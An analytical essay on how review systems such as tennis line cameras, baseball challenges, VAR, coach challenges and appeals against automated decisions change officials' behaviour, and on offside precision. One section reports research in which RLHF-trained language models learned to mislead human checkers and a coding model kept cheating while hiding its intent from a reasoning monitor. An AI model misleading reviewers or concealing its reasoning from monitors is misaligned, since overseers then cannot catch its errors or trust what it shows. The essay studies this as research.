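Tennis offers an unusually good test because cameras at some tournaments recorded where balls landed before players could challenge calls. Almog and colleagues studied 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 of them played without review. The camera records do not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred mistakes from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have treated it as in. When a player's challenge had overturned a call, they used challenge records to recover the original call.

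Before review was introduced, officials called "in" about 25% of balls that had landed out by less than 20 mm. With review, this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for factors such as the ball's speed and the score. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that had landed in by less than 20 mm was 4.1 percentage points lower.

Chance could easily explain the 4.1-point fall on its own, but mistaken "out" calls fell by a clearer 7.7 points for balls that landed in by 20 to 40 mm. The contrast between the two sides of the line is also statistically significant, though it shrinks and loses significance when the researchers compare only tournaments they observed both with and without review. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the change than for its size.

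Tennis officials had a reason to prefer mistaken "in" calls, because a wrong "out" call stops the rally and is harder to correct. The chair umpire must judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, then either award the point or have it replayed. A replay may produce a different winner than the original rally would have.

Officials seem to have cared more about the trouble a reversal would cause than about how likely it was. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials who only wanted to avoid public correction would therefore have shifted toward calling balls "out", yet they made fewer mistaken "out" calls.

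Replays may also have shown officials that they were calling too many close balls out. Before review, officials called "in" on only 43% of balls within 20 mm of the line, which fits research on how people misperceive moving objects. With review, the figure was 49%. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to make more "in" calls, but the data cannot separate learning from a wish to avoid disputes.

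After a call was reversed, officials also shifted their later close calls in the same match away from that kind of mistake. To separate the effect of being wrong from the effect of being checked, Almog and colleagues compared reversals with challenges that upheld the same kind of call. A reversed "out" call came with an extra shift of 11.5 percentage points towards "in", and a reversed "in" call with an extra 6.7 points towards "out". The difference between these two shifts could be chance, so the evidence that officials respond to correction is stronger than the evidence that one kind of correction affects them more.

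Within 100 mm of the line, officials' error rate before any correction was 1.1 percentage points lower with review. This change was not significant, and there was no sign that officials had generally become careless. The error rate fell by 2.3 points on rally shots and stayed about the same on serves overall, but it rose by 7.3 points on serves within 20 mm of the line. Extra attention may have helped less on serves because they were faster, averaging 150 km/h compared with 83 km/h for other shots.

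### What the change in behaviour is worth

Almog and colleagues show that a tournament deciding whether to buy a review system can be misled by counting the mistakes its officials make now and working out how many the system would correct. The table gives the study's figures per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line. The middle column assumes that officials go on deciding as they did before review. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

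| | No review | Review, with officials' decisions unchanged | Review, with officials' actual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls at first | 5.61 | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Mistaken "out" calls at first | 8.28 | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes corrected | 0 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| Mistakes remaining | 13.89 | 10.20 | 9.02 |

Given how officials actually decide, the system corrects fewer mistakes than expected but also leaves fewer uncorrected, because officials make fewer to begin with. In total, review reduces mistakes by 4.86 per 100 calls instead of the expected 3.68. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and corrections cost nothing, the tournament could justify spending about 32% more on the system.

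The answer changes if mistaken "in" calls do more harm. Let R be the harm from a mistaken "in" call divided by the harm from a mistaken "out" call. Measured in mistaken "out" calls, the benefit per 100 calls is:

benefit with decisions unchanged = 1.89R + 1.79

benefit with actual decisions = 1.50R + 3.36

When R is about 4, the increase in mistaken "in" calls offsets the fall in mistaken "out" calls. Above that, the increase outweighs the fall, and the simple calculation makes the system look better than it is.

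Whether a tournament should buy a review system can depend on how the system changes officials' behaviour. The researchers assume that the system costs $50,000 per court each week and covers 625 close calls, or $80 a call. For a tournament that valued avoiding a mistaken "out" call at $400 and a mistaken "in" call at $4,000, a calculation that ignored the change in behaviour would favour the purchase, but including it would reverse the decision.

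Correcting a mistake can also do harm, such as when a point is replayed after a wrong "out" call. If correcting a mistake did as much harm as leaving it, the system would have no value under the simple calculation. It would still have some value in practice, because officials made about 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 initial calls.

The 32% depends heavily on that fall in mistakes and is calculated from the raw figures. After adjustment, the fall is smaller and may be due to chance, so the 32% is better treated as an example of how much behaviour could matter than as a measured return.

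### Balls and strikes

Baseball has much more data but a less clean comparison. Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million ball and strike calls by 141 major-league umpires from 2015 to 2026, the first season with challenges. They measured every season against the strike zone that the automated system now uses. For each edge of the zone, they estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply.

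In 2026 umpires called a smaller strike zone than the trend from earlier seasons predicted, which brought it closer to the automated zone. The boundary between called balls and called strikes was about as sharp as the trend predicted. In signal detection terms, umpires had changed their criterion, but there was little sign that their sensitivity had changed beyond the existing trend.

Accordingly, umpires wrongly called strikes on 25% of four-seam fastballs just outside the automated zone, down from an average of 42% in earlier seasons. They still wrongly called balls on about 15% of those just inside it. On changeups, which are slower, they made far fewer mistakes outside the zone but more inside it, where the error rate rose from 13% to 18%.

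Challenges may not have caused this shift, because MLB introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time. The new zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom set as percentages of the batter's height. Umpires may have been learning to call it. Lee and colleagues adjust for the differences between the definitions, but every umpire got the new zone and the review system together.

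Umpires had also begun calling a smaller zone before challenges arrived. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* describes a 2025 change in how the league graded umpires. The league had allowed a margin of two inches outside the edge of the zone, but now allowed three-quarters of an inch on either side of the edge. This made it riskier to call a strike on a pitch outside the zone and safer to call a ball on one barely inside it.

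Umpires responded much as the formula for the line judge predicts. In the first weeks of the 2025 season, they were much better on pitches just outside the zone and much worse on pitches just inside it. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 92.53% in 2024 to 92.63%. Calling more balls tends to help accuracy because batters swing more often at pitches inside the zone, which leaves the umpire mostly pitches outside it. Some of the shift in 2026 may be a continued response to this grading, which involved no public correction.

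Umpires called fewer strikes, but fear of challenges alone would probably have led them to call more. When a call is clearly wrong by the cameras' measurement, pitchers and catchers challenge more often than batters do, so an umpire trying to avoid challenges would favor the pitcher.

Comparing calls within games avoids the problem of the new zone, because the zone stays the same throughout. Almog and colleagues cite one such study, *Avoiding Being Caught* by Michopoulos and others (2026), as showing that asymmetric challenge pressure can shift umpires' thresholds during a game. Pressure might be asymmetric if, for example, only one team had challenges left. If umpires then favour the team that can still challenge, a review system meant to make calls fairer could introduce a new bias.

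Individual corrections in baseball had brief effects. After camera review changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game than umpires whose calls had been upheld. After a strike was changed to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but this could be chance. Lee and colleagues found no clear change at the other edges and no detectable effect at the start of the umpire's next game, though they could have missed a small one. The season-long shift therefore probably didn't come only from individual corrections adding up.

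Umpires had tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections and a larger one for pitchers with several. These differences narrowed in 2026, most clearly for batters. But umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when the batter had two strikes and no balls.

### Losing the skill

Umpires whose calls can be challenged still have to judge every pitch. If a machine gives them the answer first, they get less practice and have less reason to maintain their skills. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied minor-league umpires who worked with an automated system and later returned to calling pitches without it. Only some leagues used the system and umpires moved between leagues, so he could compare the same umpires before, during and after their time with it.

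Umpires' accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the system. After they lost it, their accuracy fell to 2.0 points below where it had started, roughly the gap between an average umpire and one in the bottom 5%. Umpires who had spent a full season with the system were 3.6 points worse in their first game back and still about one point worse at the end of the next season. The best umpires' accuracy fell the most, by 4.7 points.

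Lack of practice explains only part of this. After the pandemic cancelled the 2020 minor-league season, umpires who missed the year were only 0.8 points worse in their first month back. Cho suggests that umpires may have had less incentive to practise once the technology arrived. Umpires who had used the system also seem to have got worse at another task. When they worked at first base, teams asked for about 0.1 more video reviews per game, a 44% increase that came entirely from calls the reviewers overturned.

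This evidence concerns help before a decision, not review after it. Tennis officials had to make each call without seeing the cameras' result, and their overall accuracy did not fall. A league that wants umpires to remain good at judging pitches therefore has a reason to use challenges rather than send umpires the machine's calls through an earpiece. The case for challenges is weaker if the machine never fails and the league never expects to need the umpire's own judgment.

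### Cards, fouls and home advantage under VAR

Evidence from football is harder to interpret because most studies count final decisions. If penalties increase after a league adopts VAR, referees may be awarding more of them, or VARs may be adding ones that referees missed.

Yellow cards should be more revealing, because the VAR could not normally review them in the seasons studied. In *When technology meets judgment*, Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues (2026) compared the Premier League with the Championship, England's second division, which had no VAR. Between 2018/19 and 2023/24, yellow cards rose by 0.99 per match in the Premier League and by 0.62 in the Championship. The 0.37 difference might mean that VAR made referees stricter even about decisions it did not cover.

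But the two leagues could diverge by more than that without VAR. Between 2016/17 and 2017/18, yellow cards fell by 0.60 per match in the Premier League and by 0.04 in the Championship. Johansen and colleagues therefore treat their yellow-card result as exploratory.

The researchers are more confident that red cards and penalties in the Premier League each rose by 0.07 per match relative to the Championship. The red-card result looks doubtful too. The Premier League had 0.06 fewer red cards per match than the Championship in 2016/17 and only 0.02 fewer in 2018/19, so the gap was already narrowing before VAR arrived. If that trend had continued, it would account for the whole effect. The penalty result has better support because penalty rates had changed similarly in the two leagues before VAR. However, penalties barely rose in the Premier League, from 0.27 to 0.28 per match, and most of the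 difference comes from a fall in the Championship.

Johansen and colleagues explain that studies elsewhere have had different results. Fouls, offsides and yellow cards fell in the top Italian and German leagues after VAR arrived, and fouls and offsides fell in China. A study of Spain's top league found no significant changes, and an earlier study of the Premier League did not find the fall in yellow cards seen in Italy and Germany. Refereeing differs between leagues, and a simple comparison of seasons also picks up changes in the rules and in how teams play.

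Players may have changed their behavior as well. A defender who expects the VAR to see a shirt pull may not attempt it, which would reduce fouls even if referees judged as before. Offside calls could fall if assistant referees keep their flags down in close cases, because a review can cancel a goal but cannot restart an attack that a flag has stopped. This would be the same preference for letting play continue that tennis officials showed.

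Research on home advantage is somewhat more consistent. Lee and colleagues describe studies in which VAR reduced referees' bias towards the home team without removing it, and the Chinese study also found a smaller home advantage. We cannot tell from such results whether referees had become fairer or video assistants were correcting their biased decisions. To find out, researchers would need to record referees' original decisions, as Almog and colleagues did in tennis.

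### Training an AI system on its reviewers' verdicts

AI systems can adapt to reviewers through training. Developers often ask people, or another AI model, to rate a system's answers, then adjust the system to produce more of the kinds of answers that were rated highly. This discourages errors reviewers notice, but it can reward errors they mistake for good work.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain obvious errors and 50 contain plausible ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the plausible ones, so they reject 55 answers and miss 45 errors. After training on their verdicts, the system still makes 100 errors, but 10 are obvious and 90 are plausible. Reviewers now miss 73 errors, yet the system seems to have improved greatly because they reject only 27 answers.

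In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models using human feedback and tested them on reading and programming tasks. After this training, people who had only a few minutes to check each answer were more likely to accept wrong ones, even though the models had not improved at the tasks.

The same can happen when the reviewer is another model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a coding model that was penalised when a monitoring model found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the coding model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

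A language model can fool its reviewers in a way that a tennis official cannot. The official can call more balls in but cannot change where they landed, and the cameras are accurate to within a few millimetres on average, so a wrong call survives mainly because nobody challenges it. A language model writes the text that its reviewers read, so training can change how convincing its wrong answers look as well as how often it gives them.

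Baseball umpires face about four challenges a game, on pitches that the players choose, and the effect of a correction seems to fade by the next game. Developers, by contrast, can train a model on many thousands of verdicts, and the resulting changes remain in every copy until someone retrains it. An umpire may also call pitches differently just from knowing that a challenge is possible. Training can favour errors that reviewers miss even if the model has no information about the reviewers or their methods.

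## Who should be able to ask for a review?

A reviewer can correct only the decisions that reach them, so how decisions are chosen for review matters a great deal. A competition can appoint an official to check every important decision, as football does with the video assistant referee (VAR). It can let the affected players or coaches request a review, as tennis, cricket and baseball do. Or it can require review of certain types of decision, whether or not anyone objects, as the NFL does with scoring plays and turnovers.

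| Review trigger | Errors it finds | Errors it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor who checks everything | Errors visible in the footage, even if no player noticed them | Errors the monitor overlooks or thinks too small | The competition, which pays for the officials and cameras |
| Affected party with limited challenges | Errors that a player or coach notices and thinks worth the risk | Unnoticed errors, minor ones, and any made after a team has run out of challenges | The team, which loses a challenge if it is wrong |
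| Automatic rule | Errors in the listed situations, whether or not anyone noticed | Errors in every other situation | The competition and spectators, who also wait for reviews of correct decisions |

An automatic rule has the advantage that nobody has to suspect a mistake before a review starts, but its boundaries are arbitrary. If NFL officials wrongly rule a pass incomplete with 2:01 left in the half, a coach normally has to challenge the call. Two seconds later, only the replay official can start the review.

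A competition that relies on challenges must also decide who may make them. NFL head coaches can now let a member of their sideline staff initiate challenges (Seifert, 2026, *NFL to allow coach's designee to initiate replay challenges*). This should catch more errors, because a head coach has other things to watch. Baseball forbids the dugout from helping players decide whether to challenge. It treats this decision as one of the players' skills and accepts that they will miss some mistakes.

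### What baseball players challenge

Lee and colleagues report that players challenged 8,447 ball and strike calls in the 1,974 games played up to 24 August 2026, or 4.28 per game. Only 1.3% of games had no challenges. The cameras overturned 4,525 of the challenged calls, or 53.6%.

Players still let many correctable calls stand. Lee and colleagues looked at pitches that the umpire had called wrongly by one to three inches when the team could still challenge. Batters challenged roughly 19% to 30% of these calls, depending on the size of the miss, while pitchers and catchers challenged roughly 31% to 65%. Some of these calls were not close, since three inches is slightly more than the width of a baseball.

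Part of the explanation is that players cannot see the pitch's measured position. Lee and colleagues made two estimates of each challenge's chance of success, one based on the pitch's exact position and the other only on what a player could know at the time. Challenge rates varied by about 21 percentage points with the estimate based on what players could know, but by only about six points over much of the range of the estimate based on exact position. However, players often declined to challenge even when the information available to them strongly suggested a mistake.

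The catcher may also have a better view than the batter. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how closely players' decisions to challenge followed the pitch's true location. The typical error was equivalent to 1.8 inches for pitchers and catchers and 2.9 inches for batters. These figures combine mistakes in seeing the pitch with mistakes in deciding whether to challenge, so they do not prove that catchers see better. But they suggest that two parties with the same right to a review may not be equally able to use it.

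### When a challenge is worth the risk

A player who suspects a mistake may still be right to keep quiet, because a failed challenge leaves the team with one fewer for later. Let q be the probability that the challenge succeeds, G the gain from correcting the call, and L the value of the challenge that the team would lose if it failed. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' rule is to challenge when:

qG > (1 − q)L

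Collecting the terms in q gives the lowest chance of success that justifies a challenge:

q > L / (G + L)

This has the same form as a reviewer's threshold for intervening, with L as the harm from being wrong and no separate penalty for the reversal. The trade-off comes from Abramitzky and others' 2012 study of tennis challenges. Lee and colleagues report that the players in that study came close to the best strategy.

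Pipping-Gamón and colleagues measure G and L in expected runs, the average number of runs teams go on to score from a given situation. Two calls from this season show how much G can vary. Both came with two outs in the first inning, when the team still had its two challenges.

Starling Marte of Kansas City was batting with two runners on base, three balls and two strikes when the umpire called a strike that ended the inning. The tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but Marte did not challenge. A fourth ball would have sent him to first base and kept the inning alive, which was worth 0.782 expected runs. Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati, batting with nobody on base, successfully challenged a strike on the first pitch he faced, but that correction was worth only 0.032 expected runs.

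A lost challenge would have reduced either team's expected runs by about the same amount, 0.090 for Marte's and 0.085 for Lowe's. Marte needed only a 10.3% chance of success to justify a challenge, while Lowe needed 72.6%. If Marte had judged the pitch's position correctly and allowed for how imprecise such impressions are, he would have put the chance of success at about 39%. He should have challenged even though the umpire was probably right. Lowe's challenge succeeded, but under the model it was usually not worth making.

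The value of L depends on what may happen later. Let C_k be the runs a team can expect to gain from future corrections when it has k challenges left. Then:

L = C_k − C_(k−1)

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimated C_k by modelling the calls a team is likely to face in the rest of the game. At each call, the team chooses the better of challenging and passing, and the average gain from those choices is the value of still having a challenge. L falls as the game goes on, because fewer calls remain, and is higher for a team's last challenge. For a home batter in the first inning with nobody out and 0.10 runs to gain, a challenge needs about a 47% chance of success to be justified with two challenges left, and 61% with one.

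Lee and colleagues found that, in practice, teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two, except when a challenge already looked likely to succeed.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues developed their policy using games from the first half of the season, then applied it to 983 later games. The table compares the policy with what teams actually did, combining both teams in each game.

| Per game | Actual challenges | Policy |
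|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Share successful | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Successful challenges | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Expected runs per successful challenge | 0.180 | 0.199 |
| Expected runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |

The policy recovers 18.5% more value with a lower success rate. Most of the improvement comes from batters, who challenge too rarely. A manager who judged players by their success rate would discourage challenges that are unlikely to succeed but still worth making, such as Marte's.

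The gain is small in absolute terms, about one run every 12 games. The additional challenges, at 15 seconds each, would lengthen the average game by about 23 seconds. The estimated gain assumes that the same pitches would have followed each corrected call and that players could apply the rule within two seconds. A team could more realistically teach its players to challenge more readily when a lot depends on the call or little of the game remains.

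Better strategy cannot correct errors that players don't notice. A player who knew exactly where every pitch had gone would recover 1.347 runs per game. Teams recover about a third of that, and the policy would recover about 40%. A system that checked every pitch could correct nearly all of these errors, so the challenge format gives up most of the available correction. An automatic rule could recover some of it. For example, if the cameras had checked every called third strike, they would have caught the error against Marte whether or not he noticed it.

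### Coach challenges in football

Football is testing a challenge system, Football Video Support (FVS), for competitions that cannot afford a VAR. The IFAB (2024) extended trials of FVS as a cost-effective alternative to VAR. According to FIFA's *Football Video Support moving forwards and gaining global momentum* (2025), only the head coach, or the senior team official present if the coach is absent, can request a review. To do so, the coach twirls a finger in the air and hands a card to the fourth official. Players may ask their coach to request a review.

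FIFA's *What is Football Video Support?* explains that each team has two review requests and keeps any request that changes the decision. The reviewable incidents and the standard for changing a decision are much the same as under VAR. But no video official checks incidents in the background, so a plainly wrong penalty decision stands if neither coach asks for a review.

The referee also works with less evidence. The pictures come from the television broadcast, and nobody helps the referee interpret them (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). World Soccer Talk's *FIFA's potential rule change* quotes Pierluigi Collina, who chairs FIFA's referees committee, as saying that with so few cameras "only obvious offside can be spotted". A coach who correctly suspects a narrow offside may lose the challenge because the footage cannot prove it.

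A coach's request for a review may put less pressure on the referee than a VAR's recommendation. The VAR is a neutral colleague who has seen the replay, while a coach has an obvious interest in the result. Referees should therefore find it easier to reject a coach's request, although more of the reviews will probably be unnecessary.

Italy's men's third tier, Spain's third tier and Spain's top women's league adopted FVS for the whole season in August 2025. Italy's third tier had played about 200 matches with it by the start of October. GOAL also mentions trials in Malta. England will follow in January 2027, from the last 16 of the EFL Trophy, a cup mainly for clubs in the third and fourth divisions (Tutto C's *L'Inghilterra abbraccia l'FVS*). Coaches there will have two challenges per match, according to iefimerida.gr's *Αλλάζει το VAR στην Αγγλία* (2026). In a survey by the Newcastle United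 Supporters Trust, some members wanted challenges in the Premier League too.

The published results so far are mostly individual cases. At the 2025 Under-20 World Cup, reviews cancelled an Australian equaliser against Argentina, overturned a penalty decision in Mexico's draw with Spain, and led to a red card for a Paraguayan player who kicked an opponent. These cases show that coaches can catch serious mistakes. FIFA has reported how many matches in Italy used FVS, but not how many challenges succeeded or how many errors coaches didn't challenge, so we can't yet compare it with VAR.

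### Appeals by people affected by automated decisions

When a machine makes a decision about a person, that person often knows something a monitor does not. A cricketer given out caught may know that the ball never touched the bat. Someone refused a loan may know that the lender has confused them with another person of the same name. A monitor who sees only the lender's records could check the decision carefully and still approve it.

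European Union law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a company may make such a decision because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

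The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company can have an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

Users of online platforms have a right to complain about a decision whether a person or a machine made it. Under the Digital Services Act, they have at least six months to complain free of charge about the removal of a post. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform.

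People have to know about a decision before they can contest it. The GDPR therefore requires organisations to disclose that they make automated decisions of this kind, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain a removal and say whether they used automated means. But a notice helps only if people read it and understand what they can do. Even batters, who hear every call as it happens and know how to challenge it, contest fewer than a third of the clear errors described above.

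People may rarely appeal when conditions are less favourable, as in American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of the in-network claims that insurers denied in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials. Many of the denials did not come from an automated system, and some were too small or too plainly correct to be worth contesting. But with so few appeals, even a generous process could correct only a tiny share of the wrong denials.

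Suppose a lender's system refuses 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly, and half of the wrongly refused and half of the rest learn that they can appeal. Of those who know, 30% of the wrongly refused appeal and 5% of the others do. The lender receives 375 appeals and, if its reviewers make no mistakes, reverses 150 decisions, or 40% of those appealed. If the lender informs everyone and people respond at the same rates, it receives 750 appeals and reverses 300 decisions. The reversal rate is still 40%, although the lender has corrected twice as many errors. Even then, 700 wrongly refused applicants have not appealed.

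Cost also affects who appeals. A baseball team pays for a challenge only if it fails, but a person spends time on an appeal whether or not it succeeds. If K is the cost of that time and effort, an appeal is worthwhile when:

qG > K

Suppose an appeal takes effort worth €50. Someone with €200 at stake should appeal if their chance of success is above 25%, but someone with €40 at stake should not appeal even if they are certain to win. An error that costs 10,000 people €40 each, or €400,000 in total, may therefore produce hardly any appeals. Appealing is also harder for someone who struggles with the language or cannot take time off work, so the people who appeal may not be those most harmed by mistakes.

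Limiting the number of appeals, as sports do, would make little sense for automated decisions about people. A team can save its challenges for the important calls in a game, but a person may face only one important decision, and someone who has lost an earlier appeal could still be right about the next one. An organisation that receives too many weak appeals would do better to explain its decisions more clearly, so that people can judge their chances.

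In baseball, the batter can challenge a pitch wrongly called a strike and the catcher can challenge one wrongly called a ball, so each kind of error harms someone who can ask for a review. Loan appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, because people who wrongly receive loans have no reason to complain. Complaints about removed posts are similarly one-sided. An automatic rule, such as reviewing every loan above a certain amount, could find some of the wrongful approvals.

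## What happens when measurement is more precise than the rule intended?

Football's offside rule exists to stop attackers from waiting near the opponents' goal for a long pass. When a teammate plays the ball, an attacker in the opponents' half is in an offside position if any part of the head, body or feet is nearer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. The arm counts only above the armpit. McKee and Van Bussel (2026) recount how lawmakers have relaxed the rule over time. Since 1925 an attacker has needed only two opponents nearer the goal line instead of three, and since 1990 an attacker level with the second-last defender has been onside.

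An assistant referee running along the touchline can judge only roughly whether an attacker is level with a defender, but video officials applying the same rule now measure it to the centimetre. In November 2020 they disallowed a goal by Leeds United's Patrick Bamford because part of his arm was offside. According to The Express Tribune (2021), he was pointing to where he wanted the ball. Pointing gave him no head start on the defender, so the decision followed the wording of the rule without serving its purpose.

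### How exact can an offside decision be?

To judge offside, the VAR must first find the moment when the passer touched the ball. A typical broadcast camera takes 50 pictures a second, or one every 0.02 seconds. If an attacker runs towards goal while a defender steps the other way, they may pass each other at 10 metres a second. Between two pictures, their relative position then changes by:

10 m/s × 0.02 s = 0.2 m

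If the VAR uses the video frame nearest to the kick, the measured gap between the players can be wrong by up to 10 cm, and by 5 cm on average. The foot also stays on the ball for about a hundredth of a second. These two players move another 10 cm relative to each other in that time, so the laws specify that the first contact counts.

More frequent pictures reduce the error. The semi-automated system that the Premier League introduced in April 2025 uses up to 30 cameras, several of which take 100 pictures a second, according to the league's *Semi-automated offside technology*. Software tracks up to 10,000 points on each player's body, suggests the moment of the kick and draws the lines. The VAR then confirms that the software has chosen the right moment, players and body parts. The league does not use a sensor in the ball, but the balls at the 2022 World Cup contained one that sent data 500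 times a second.

| Readings per second | Players' relative movement between readings | Largest error from using the nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (typical broadcast camera) | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 100 (fastest Premier League cameras) | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| 500 (ball sensor) | 2 cm | 1 cm |

These figures cover only the timing of the kick. The system can also misplace a toe or a shoulder, especially when other players block the view. But most players pass each other more slowly than this, and software can estimate where they were between two frames.

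### The Premier League's thicker lines

Before the 2021/22 season, the Premier League began drawing thicker lines on its offside images. If the attacker's line overlaps the defender's, the attacker is onside. The league says it wanted to give attackers the benefit of the doubt and prevent "toenail" offsides. Football's lawmakers set no maximum thickness, as Sky Sports noted at the time, so a competition could make this change without rewriting the law. Analyisport's *Semi-Automated Offside in the Premier League* puts the league's tolerance margin, within which an attacker is ruled onside, at 5 cm.

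The league kept the thicker lines when it automated the drawing. In the second round of this season, a goal stood because Dedic's position fell within them, and all five members of the KMI Panel agreed with the decision. The main benefit of automation has been speed. According to Analyisport, the average offside check fell from 64 to 39 seconds.

When it introduced the system, the Premier League said that its offside calls that season had been 100% correct. A camera system that can be wrong by centimetres could not establish this for the closest calls, and the margin deliberately allows some goals that the law would forbid. The figure makes sense only if it means that VARs followed the league's procedure.

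A margin meant only to cover measurement error should shrink when measurement improves. The new cameras halved the largest timing error in the table, but the league kept its lines unchanged for consistency. The margin therefore also seems intended to spare attackers from decisions that few people think the rule was meant to produce.

### Does a margin only move the line?

A 5 cm margin is no less arbitrary than a line at zero, since an attacker 4.9 cm ahead now scores while one 5.1 cm ahead does not. But the margin changes who suffers from measurement errors. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, so that about two-thirds of measurements fall within 2.5 cm of the truth.

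| Attacker's true position | Chance of an offside decision without a margin | With a 5 cm margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm onside | 16% | 0.1% |
| Exactly level | 50% | 2% |
| 5 cm offside | 98% | 50% |
| 10 cm offside | Nearly 100% | 98% |

Without a margin of tolerance, an attacker who is exactly level has an even chance of having a goal disallowed. A 5 cm margin shifts that even chance to an attacker who is 5 cm offside and has less reason to complain. The margin leads to more decisions that are wrong under the written law, but nearly all of them favour the attacker.

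Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to disallow a fair goal than to allow an unfair one. If attackers are about equally likely to be in any of these positions, an attacker measured at exactly 5 cm offside is actually offside 98% of the time. Under the formula for the intervention threshold, ignoring any harm from the reversal itself, requiring 98% certainty makes sense only if wrongly disallowing a goal does about 43 times as much harm as wrongly allowing one. If the measurement error were twice as large, the same 5 cm margin would require 84% certainty, and the ratio would be about five. Measurement error alone is therefore a weak justification for a 5 cm margin when tracking is accurate.

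Cricket's Umpire's Call is a different kind of margin because it favours the umpire's decision instead of always favouring one side. For the predicted path of the ball, it applies when less than half of the ball would have hit the stumps, a band about 3.6 cm wide. The rule relies on the umpire's judgment where the prediction is least certain, which is sensible as long as umpires do better than chance on such balls.

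A millimetre can still decide a review at either edge of the band, but only for one kind of call at each edge. If the prediction changes from just clipping the stumps to just missing them, the result changes only if the umpire had given the batter out. If it changes from just under half the ball hitting the stumps to just over half, the result changes only if the umpire had said not out.

As a margin for measurement error, however, the band is lopsided. A ball that the system expects to miss by a millimetre might well have hit, but the review still overturns an "out" decision. This fits cricket's tradition of giving the batter the benefit of the doubt. The band's fixed width is also a compromise, since predictions become less certain the further the ball still had to travel.

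Tennis line calls include no margin for measurement error. Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 mm, on a ball 67 mm across. The men's tour treats the system's readings as the truth, and so do Almog and colleagues. Some balls that the system puts a millimetre out must have touched the line. But there is no obvious reason in tennis to prefer one kind of mistake to the other, and a margin would only create a new line a few millimetres away.

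### Rewriting the offside law

Arsène Wenger, FIFA's chief of global football development, has proposed a larger change. Under his "daylight" rule, an attacker is onside if any part of the body that can legally score is level with the defender, so offside requires a visible gap between the two players. The Canadian Premier League began testing the rule in April 2026. FIFA wanted to see whether the change would make decisions clearer, improve the flow of the game and encourage attacking play. Henderson (2026) reports in *Arsene Wenger's 'daylight' offside goal used for the first time* that Alejandro Diaz of Pacific FC scored the first goal allowed only because of the new rule, in a 2–2 draw with Halifax Wanderers.

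Offside decisions fell by 54% in the trial, and there were 13 more goals in 112 matches, according to ta3's *Futbalová revolúcia sa zrejme nekoná* (2026), which cites the BBC. That is about one extra goal every nine matches. The league also let coaches challenge decisions through Football Video Support, which softened the trial's effects in a way that most competitions could not copy.

In October, however, the proposal failed to win enough support from the former players, coaches and referees who advise IFAB. According to Morina's *Pas 108 ndeshjesh testimi, FIFA merr vendim mbi idenë e Wengerit* (2026), The Times reported in November that FIFA would abandon it. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *FIFA takes 'daylight offside' trials to Canadian league* describes an alternative, judging offside by the attacker's torso, as a compromise.

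The daylight rule would still leave arguments about centimetres, because officials would have to decide whether the attacker's trailing heel was level with the defender, and a camera could place it a centimetre to either side. But an attacker who is barely offside today has gained almost nothing, whereas one who was barely offside under the daylight rule would have a head start of most of a body's length. Yet an attacker who was barely onside would have nearly the same head start, so the rule would also allow the advantage that offside is supposed to prevent. Judging offside by the torso would be a smaller change. It would have saved Bamford's goal if his torso was onside, without giving fast attackers a whole stride's head start.

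### Three reasons why exact enforcement goes wrong

In the 2000s, legal scholars asked whether technology should enforce laws to the letter. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) describe this literature on "perfect enforcement" in *Inside Baseball*. Rich, for example, considers a device that stops a car from starting if it detects too much alcohol on the driver's breath. It would prevent many accidents, but it could also strand someone who has had two glasses of wine and needs to escape a wildfire. Scholars also argued that disobedience is sometimes productive, and that social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking.

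Most of these scholars assumed that the technology would at least measure accurately. Speed cameras show why this assumption matters. As Wang and colleagues explain, many camera systems fine only drivers who exceed the limit by several miles an hour, partly because a camera may be slightly inaccurate. The margin also exists because police officers do not usually fine people for driving one mile an hour too fast, and the public would probably turn against cameras that did. A perfectly accurate camera would remove only the first reason for the margin.

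Complaints about over-precise decisions can therefore have different causes. A useful test is to ask whether a perfect measurement would end the complaint.

| Problem | Example | Would perfect measurement help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
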